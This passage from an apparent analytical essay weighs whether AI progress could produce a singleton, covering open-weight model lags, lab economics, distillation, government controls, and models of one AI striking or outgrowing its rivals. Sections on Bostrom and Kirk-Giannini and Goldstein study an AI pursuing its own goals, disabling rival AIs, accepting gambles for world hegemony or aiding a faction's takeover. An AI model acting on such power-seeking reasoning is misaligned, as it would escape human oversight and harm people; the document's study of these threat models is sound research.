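Counting each model separately makes a company's lead look shorter than it is, because companies often beat their own records. By the release dates on Epoch's list, OpenAI held the record for 86 per cent of those 39 months, including three spells of six to seven months since September 2024. Its rivals' completed spells lasted between 16 and 84 days. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes leadership in market share, investors and attention, which it says passed from OpenAI to Google and then, by spring 2026,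 to Anthropic. That kind of leadership can shift without any change in the best test scores.

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leaders mostly sell access to closed models, which stay on machines they control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model lags by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag shows how long ago closed models reached Kimi's level, but not how long Moonshot will need to reach their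 current level.

Other groups made the same comparison with other tests. Epoch AI averaged the lag over the months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

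| Measured by | Tests | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, a model from June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

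It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, so the lag in general ability may have grown slightly. AISI previously estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to ten months, so that lag has shortened. The cybersecurity figures are also uncertain, since Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

### What public scores may hide

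Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, intentionally or not, which may explain why followers look closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index, so that 60 per cent of the index relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

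Scores can also make a follower look weaker than it is. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A hacking test of the published model would therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

How much computing a developer spends on each answer also matters. On the revised index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model. Two developers with equally good models could get very different amounts of research out of them if only one has enough chips to run its model at full effort.

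The largest unknown is developers' unreleased models. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached those scores earlier, in private. The true lag between two developers is the public lag, plus the time the leader holds back its model, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is three months, and the leader waits four months to release while the follower waits one, the true lag is six months.

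These delays can change without outsiders noticing. If the leading developer starts keeping its best models private for longer, its lead in public scores shrinks even if its real lead is growing.

### Why so few developers lead

A developer pays once to train a model, however many customers use it. This limits how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay $200 billion a year beyond what it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $40 billion a year. At most five developers with equal shares can break even. If that amount doubles to $400 billion while the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $120 billion, only three can.

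Fixed costs of this kind favour an oligopoly more than a monopoly, because when one company leaves the market, more revenue is left for the rest. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models. A fall from four to one would require something else, such as one company leading with capabilities that customers can't get elsewhere, a merger, or government help.

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows how expensive it is to remain a leading AI developer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion that quarter, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure,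 which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Hardly any newcomer could make commitments that large. But they also make a leader fragile, because it has to keep growing very fast to pay for them.

Revenue from one model helps pay for the next, which is why Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the contest between open and closed models as mostly economic. It suggests that closed developers might also train their models directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines sees much less of that feedback.

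However, a leading developer can charge high prices only briefly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, less than eleven weeks after Artificial Analysis first tested Astra. A company that stops improving its models therefore soon loses the income it expected, even if it was far ahead.

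A well-funded developer also needs access to chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If that pace holds, roughly half of all capacity ever installed is less than nine months old, and a developer that can't buy chips for nine months loses about half its share. This growth also helps a rich newcomer, who can compete for new chips without needing the old ones. Export controls restrict Chinese developers' purchases, but imperfectly. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

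Developers may find it easier to keep secrets as AI takes over research. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) describes Bostrom's argument that human employees have their own interests and may leak secrets, whereas the parts of an AI system share its goal and have no reason to. Even a rival that learns the leader's method needs time to switch to it. But people were still closely involved in most of Anthropic's research in August 2026, so they knew a great deal that they could take to another employer. An AI that does research can't resign, but a thief who copies its weights gets the equivalent of the leader's whole AI workforce.

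### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can concentrate AI by deciding who may use it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the United States began to do this. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

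A company that must withdraw its best products when a ministry orders it to is far from being a singleton. The state is more likely to benefit from such control. If the US government pooled all the country's AI computing power behind one project, that project could have about seven times as much as China has received since 2022. This is an upper limit, because the chips belong to many owners who use them for other things, and foreign developers can rent some of them.

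Control over access also gives other countries a reason to build or adopt alternatives. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's two models lost access to them for 19 days. A foreign government that wants to avoid this can run an open-weight model on its own machines, even if the model is some months behind, and pay to develop a better one. Stricter controls on the leading models make this independence more valuable, so a policy meant to keep AI under one country's control can increase the number of serious developers elsewhere.

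### How followers catch up

Published research lets followers reproduce a discovery without repeating the failed attempts. Wu argues that rivals who start from the same scientific knowledge can often reach a similar breakthrough on their own soon afterwards, so guarding the leader's secrets doesn't stop them. Wu also thought powerful AI might be simple enough for small teams to build in secret. Computing costs since then make this unlikely at the frontier, although a discovery that made training far cheaper could change that.

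Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, though the follower still needs chips and a capable model to start from. It can't begin until it has access to the leader's model, so distillation shortens the lag without removing it, and the follower has to add something of its own to take the lead.

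Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

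Moonshot attributes the gains of its earlier model, Kimi K3, to innovations in architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot improved K3 after American developers had tightened their defences against distillation. By Raschka's measure, the lag at launch fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. This counts against the strongest version of the American claim, that Chinese progress comes from distillation alone. Distillation may still have played a large role. Maier explains that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so anything K3 had learned from other models would have carried over. The new defences also may not stop all distillation.

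A rival could catch up with the leader at once by stealing its model's weights. It would still need chips to run the model, and improving the model would take skills and records that the weights don't contain. The rival would start to fall behind again as soon as the leader built a better model, unless it could steal that one too or use the stolen model to do the research.

Open-weight release spreads AI the furthest, because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them. But people can't run the largest of these models at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights and needs data-centre hardware. Open-weight release therefore mainly benefits companies and governments that have such hardware but could not have trained the model themselves.

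Publishing a model's weights makes most commercial sense for a developer that is behind, because it gives up little revenue, gains users and forces the leaders to cut their prices. A leader would have much more to lose by giving its best model away, so the supply of open-weight models near the frontier might disappear if one of their makers overtook the closed laboratories. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. As a result, each level of capability spreads widely after a few months, but only a handful of companies have the newest capability.

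### Whether a close race stays close

A close race between developers is only weak evidence against a singleton, because people who expect a singleton also expect a close race at this stage. They think developers will stay near one another until self-improvement becomes fast enough for one of them to pull away. Suppose someone starts out thinking a singleton and a multipolar outcome equally likely. They believe there was an 80 per cent chance of seeing a close race in 2026 if a singleton is on the way, and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing the close race should lower their probability of a singleton only from 50 to 47 per cent.

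A close race reduces the time a leader has to act, so it makes a singleton harder to achieve at any given speed of self-improvement. GPT-4 offers a partial test of how much a longer lead helps. It was the leading model for about a year, but by the end of that year OpenAI had capable rivals. However, people did almost all AI research at the time, so OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to speed up its own progress by much. A year's lead might help far more if the developer's AI does most of the research.

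How the lag changes over time would be better evidence than its current size, because the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage as progress speeds up. If AI began to improve four times as fast, a follower three months behind would have to cut the lag to about three weeks to keep the ratio of their capabilities the same. Distillation might also get faster, since AI can help with it, but followers would still have to wait for the leader to release a model.

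A leader that stopped selling access to its models would prevent rivals from distilling or renting them. Rivals would be left with theft, former employees, published work and their own research. Theft might yield less as AI improved security, and former employees might yield less as AI replaced staff. But the leader would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and its customers would move to competitors, who could then afford to train better models.

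The leading company could bear the loss of sales from withholding its models if a government or very patient investors paid its bills, or if self-improvement were so fast that it needed to withhold them for only a few weeks. Otherwise, it has to keep selling the product that helps its rivals catch up.

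## Whether a leading AI could disable or outgrow its rivals

The third premise of the argument from AI is that the leader turns its lead into control over its rivals. The owners of a better model, or the AI acting on its own, would still have to disable the other projects, frighten them into stopping, or grow so much larger that their resistance no longer mattered.

### Bostrom on decisive strategic advantage

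In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a modest head start can become decisive if progress is fastest near the end. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Nine months after it starts, each project reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover point, beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover point, and Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

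Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human government to use such an advantage, because less would hold it back. Wu quotes his list of restraints on people: "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". Leaders with bounded utility functions value outcomes only up to some limit. Those who already run a rich and safe country would gain little from ruling the world and could lose everything. A non-maximising rule, such as never striking first, forbids some actions even when they would benefit the country. Leaders may also doubt that their advantage is real, and they need officers, officials and voters to cooperate.

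A participant in the reading group on the book imagined a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or destruction. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945, but an AI that valued resources without limit would accept it if the world were worth more than twice what it already had. Not every AI would have such goals, and Wu objects that an AI with several goals might find a plan that served them better than seizing power. But even an AI that seeks nothing for itself could make human leaders more likely to use an advantage, because a ruler whose AI can run the army and the civil service no longer needs many people to cooperate.

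Christiano doubted that a single project could gain such an advantage. In a reply that Katja Grace published with her summary of Bostrom's chapter, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The required multiple has since fallen because the projects have grown. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $68 billion a year, and it would have to grow roughly 1,800-fold to match world output of about $120 trillion.

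A leading AI might also be able to dominate without outproducing everyone else. Participants in the reading group pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. The Spanish took rulers hostage, recruited the empires' local enemies and carried diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that an AI takeover might likewise look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The conquests show that a small group can win without a larger economy, but its success may depend heavily on luck and on its enemies already being divided.

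### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask a narrower question, which is whether the first AI could strike before the second can protect itself. Their model, which they posted as a draft for comment, has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins.
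- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

By assumption, an attack permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't completed its defence and always fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the earliest attack comes at TT + AT and the earliest defence at LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore wins if

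TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides and drops out, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

A follower that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

The cancellation assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both AIs. If the follower's developers spend an extra month making their AI safe, that month adds to the lag. The cancellation also makes the model differ from Bostrom's example, where the outcome depends on progress speeding up near the end of takeoff. In the model, changes in the rate of progress during takeoff don't matter, because an attack on an undefended rival works however small the attacker's advantage in capability.

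To turn the inequality into probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the three remaining durations as normally distributed. The quantity LT + DT − AT is then also normally distributed, and the first AI wins whenever it is above zero. They work through two cases, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | nearly 1 |
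| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the first case, LT + DT − AT averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so it almost never falls below zero. In the second, it averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4 and is above zero only about three times in a thousand. These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates. Nobody has observed such an attack, so the real uncertainty is far wider than these standard deviations.

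A cruder method only requires ranking the lag, the attack time and the defence time by length. The first AI wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects lags of months, attacks that take days and defences that take half as long might estimate a 92 per cent chance that at least one of these conditions holds, which would make the chance of a unipolar outcome at least 92 per cent.

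### What a three-month lag would mean

Suppose the follower is 90 days behind the leader on average, which is close to the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in late 2026. The follower survives only if the leader's attack takes at least as long as the lag and the follower's defence combined. Suppose also that the defence takes 30 days on average, that the lag and the defence time each have a standard deviation of 15 days, and that the standard deviation of the attack time is a third of its mean. The leader's chance of winning is then 98 per cent if an attack takes 60 days on average, 50 per cent if it takes 120 days, 17 per cent if it takes 180 days, and 2 per cent if it takes a year.

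The answer therefore depends on how long an attack takes, which is the factor with the least evidence. To disable a rival permanently, an AI would have to deal with backups, other data centres and staff who could rebuild the system, which suggests the attack would take months. But that estimate comes from human experience, and an AI able to attempt such an attack might plan much faster than people do.

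Faster AI favours the leader even if it speeds up attack and defence equally, because the follower's lag stays the same. If an attack takes 150 days and a defence 30, the difference is 120 days and the follower survives a 90-day lag. If both times are halved, the difference shrinks to 60 days and the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for limiting the resources that AIs can reach, since slowing both attack and defence helps the follower. In their example, the attack time is 100, the defence time 50 and the lag 51, so the follower's defence is ready at 101, just too late. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready in time, at 126.

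Defenders can also start before their own AI is ready. The model measures defence time from the end of the follower's takeoff, but people and ordinary software can find and repair weaknesses much earlier. If they finish 60 days before the follower's takeoff ends, the defence time is effectively −60 days, and a leader with a 90-day lag has only 30 days to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such a head start, which would also make it harder for an AI to disempower people.

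### Whether the leader would choose to attack

An AI that could win might still prefer not to try. Let V be the value it places on attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If its chance of success is p, it does better by attacking when pV + (1 − p)F > N, or

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

With V at 100, N at 50 and F at 0, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if coexistence is worth only 10, and rises to 90 per cent if it is worth 90. If N is 50 but retaliation lowers F to −100, the threshold is 75 per cent.

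Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think most such AIs would value victory far more than coexistence, and coexistence only a little more than a failed attack. They therefore expect attacks unless failure carries a heavy penalty. They suggest giving AIs goals that rivals can do little to frustrate, such as limited or short-term ones, and encouraging trade that an attacker would lose. These measures look easier than rebuilding the world's computer security, but they work only if developers can reliably control what an AI values, which would require solving much of the alignment problem first.

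An AI may also not know that it is in the lead, especially if developers keep their best models private. A follower's attack on the leader succeeds only if the leader's lead time (LT) plus the follower's attack time (AT) is less than the leader's defence time, and the follower has no defence while it prepares the attack. An AI that might be second therefore has good reason to defend itself first. The leader is also less likely to beat all its rivals when there are more of them. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of five independent rivals, its chance of beating them all is 59 per cent. The chance is higher if the rivals share software with the same weaknesses.

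### What the model leaves out

The model excludes bargaining. Suppose two AIs contest resources worth 100, the leader would win a war with 80 per cent probability, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The leader can expect 70 from war and the follower 10, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the leader between 70 and 90.

The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational parties might still fight if they have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or if they can't commit to keeping a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems apply here. Commitment is a problem because a follower that hands over resources makes the leader stronger, and the leader can still attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between AIs and people, where he expects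 both problems to be especially likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. These problems complicate the advice about secrecy, which can give an AI less reason to attack by leaving it unsure of its position, but can also make it harder for two AIs to agree on terms because they are unsure of each other's strength.

The model also has only one round, and a completed defence lasts for ever. In practice, new software brings new weaknesses, and the leader can try again. A 5 per cent chance of success each year gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success over 20 years. The follower can also benefit from repeated rounds, by learning from failed attacks, retaliating or finding allies.

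Whether a real attack succeeds depends on more than who finishes first, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this rule with one from the economics of conflict, in which the leader's chance of winning depends on relative capability. In the simplest version, that chance is the leader's capability divided by the two sides' combined capability. On the growth curves discussed earlier, a lead that stays at a ratio of 1.22 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. A lead that has grown to a ratio of 9 gives 90 per cent, and one of 121 gives 99 per cent. Under this rule, the shape of takeoff does matter, as Bostrom said. Other versions use the difference in capability instead of the ratio, and can favour the leader even when the ratio is shrinking.

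Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model describes a conflict between AIs and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. Victory in the model therefore doesn't make an AI a singleton, because an AI that has disabled every rival AI doesn't yet control the governments, armies and factories that people run without it.

### Offence, defence and nuclear weapons

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defences may take longer than attacks, and draw on research about the offence-defence balance in cybersecurity. Suppose an attacker and a defender both search the defender's software for flaws. If each finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attack succeeds. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them. For a system with ten flaws, where both sides have the same chance of finding each one, the results are:

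| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker knows a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019 how more effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A lead in capability can disrupt this pattern. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of the software flaws and the defender finds 90 per cent, the attacker has an opening 65 per cent of the time. But once the defender finds 99 per cent, even an attacker who finds every flaw has an opening only about 10 per cent of the time. A leader's advantage would therefore be greatest while defenders are still finding the flaws in old software.

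A leader that could break into any computer would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts it with a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work but no state becomes able to overpower all the others.

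*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's military capability would have to leap ahead very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and the leader would have to prevent nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence.

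The leader would need near-perfect results to disarm a nuclear rival. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, and the outcomes are independent, at least one gets through 63 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is still about 10 per cent, and the leader can't test the whole operation in advance. The outcomes might not be independent, however. A single method of tracking submarines could reveal them all at once, which would make complete success more likely, but would also make complete failure more likely if the method had a flaw. Few governments would take the risk, though an AI with unlimited goals and secure backups might.

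### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could act before finding out whether a superintelligence can disarm them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

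Sabotage shortens the lag in the inequality. If a rival is 90 days behind and sets the leader back by 60 days, the lag falls to 30 days. A follower could therefore maintain a stalemate without ever matching the leader's research, as long as it could keep sabotaging the leader.

Sabotage has to come before a rival's superintelligence exists, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that if a state could still deter its rival afterwards, the superintelligence would not have given the rival a decisive advantage. States therefore need to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it. A huge data centre is easy to see, but it looks the same whether it is used to serve customers or to improve the AI it runs. AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, and no rival has treated that as a reason to attack.

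Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that sabotage might not work. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge who was ahead. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence, which would give rivals a strong motive to act early.

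The most believable threat is covert sabotage that delays the leader by weeks, because it carries the least risk of war. It is also the easiest for a determined leader to absorb. Destroying the leader's data centres would delay it far longer, but a threat to do so is less believable against a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive has reason not to race for it. A rival with the same belief would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. They allow exceptions if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project can stay secret, or the rival thinks it might win the race. The last exception probably applies while the leading countries are only months apart, so the danger of a preventive attack would grow as one country pulled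 further ahead.

The state that wins the race could also lose control of its AI. An AI that can defeat a superpower's army can presumably defeat its own state's army too, and the rapid progress that makes a decisive lead possible leaves little time for safety work. Even an obedient AI would be dangerous, because it would give its controllers enormous power over their own country. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which someone gains control of the system and uses it to take over the government.

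Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. It does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, and each side would race whatever it expected the other to do. Inspections can help in a trust dilemma by giving each side grounds for confidence. But the confidence needed may be very high. If holding back while the other races is worth −10 instead of 1, a state should hold back only if it is more than 92 per cent sure that its rival will too.

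The argument is meant for people who accept its assumptions, and a government could reject one of them. It might think its engineers can keep control of a superintelligence, or that AI will bring a large but not decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would be separate from the wider economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to automating AI research sell their models to the public and use the same kinds of chips for research as for serving customers. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

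### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a three-year lead should be enough at 10 times the speed, and a lead of about four months at 100 times.

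A project can get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because every project can use the published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore leads. Kokotajlo didn't expect spying and leaks to speed up as much as research would. Kokotajlo also didn't think a coalition of rivals would rule out such a lead, since a coalition that successfully pooled its research would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage.

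In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with one measured in time. If the industrial world made 30 important discoveries a year, a 30-year lead was 900 discoveries, and a project with 90 more secret discoveries than its nearest rival would have been three years ahead. At ten times the pace, the same 90 discoveries give a lead of less than four months, and they are still only a tenth of the 900. Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has.

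The leader can still reach a lead of 900 discoveries if it makes a large enough share of them itself. Suppose the world makes 300 discoveries a year, and the leader makes 30 per cent of them in secret and its rival 20 per cent. The gap grows by 30 a year and takes 27 years to reach 900. If the world makes 3,000 a year, the gap reaches 900 in less than three years. This fits Kokotajlo's revised guess that a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

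Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, but did not expect a company to do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control from within, for instance by lobbying with the help of AI.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not have to attack or threaten anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether the leader in AI could simply become most of the world economy. At present, a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. With AI and robots it could, and those workers would produce still more output. The essay acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration, but models one with the equation

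Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. This is the earlier growth equation with β at −1. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while everyone else forms a single bloc with 40 per cent and grows at 2 per cent:

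| Year | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The essay *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this effect to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another, so that the distance between them grows. Most of the change in the table comes in the last few years, so other countries might not see a reason to react until very late.

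If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country started to accelerate at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might get there alone, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share that starts at a quarter can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent.

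No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would force each side to rebuild industries that it now relies on others for. In Davidson's illustration, this might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and the temporary loss would matter little if output were soon doubling every year. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to cut off trade to get terms that let it keep outgrowing its partners.

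Davidson thinks the spread of technology is a much better objection. Followers can copy what leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

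Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader progresses 100 times as fast as people do, human engineers who take its products apart will learn only how to make obsolete ones. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. They came closer to agreeing about a follower six months behind during a software explosion. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage could equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. Copying might then be too slow, at least until the leader's software stopped improving so quickly and the follower's AI caught up.

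How fast factories and robots could multiply before that happened remained in dispute. If other countries stood still, a leader with 25 per cent of the world's useful physical capital would have to triple it to match theirs, and a leader with 5 per cent would have to increase it nineteenfold. To do this in six months, the first would have to double its capital every four months or slightly faster, and the second about every six weeks. Kokotajlo thought even a small country could manage this if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson was unsure that physical capital could double in less than three months so soon after a software explosion. Manufacturing has never grown at close to these speeds, so the argument depends on machines that nobody has built.

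Other countries would also have ways to resist. They could tax factories on their soil, even American-owned ones. A firm that the leader can't easily replace could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the follower. One such firm is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to get around such a firm by buying it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides.

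Members of the leading bloc might also hesitate, for fear that some of their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls on chips.

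A country with 99 per cent of world output would still not be a singleton if others could threaten it with unacceptable damage. North Korea produces well under a thousandth of world output, but its nuclear weapons still deter attack. The leader would have to turn its wealth into a defence that neutralised such weapons, so outgrowing its rivals peacefully might only postpone the military problem.

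Davidson also considers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim 60 per cent of the solar system, its relative position would stay the same. But if the first to arrive could keep others out, a country with a small lead in launching self-replicating machines could end up owning nearly all of the solar system.

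## Whether many AI systems could act as one agent and remain one

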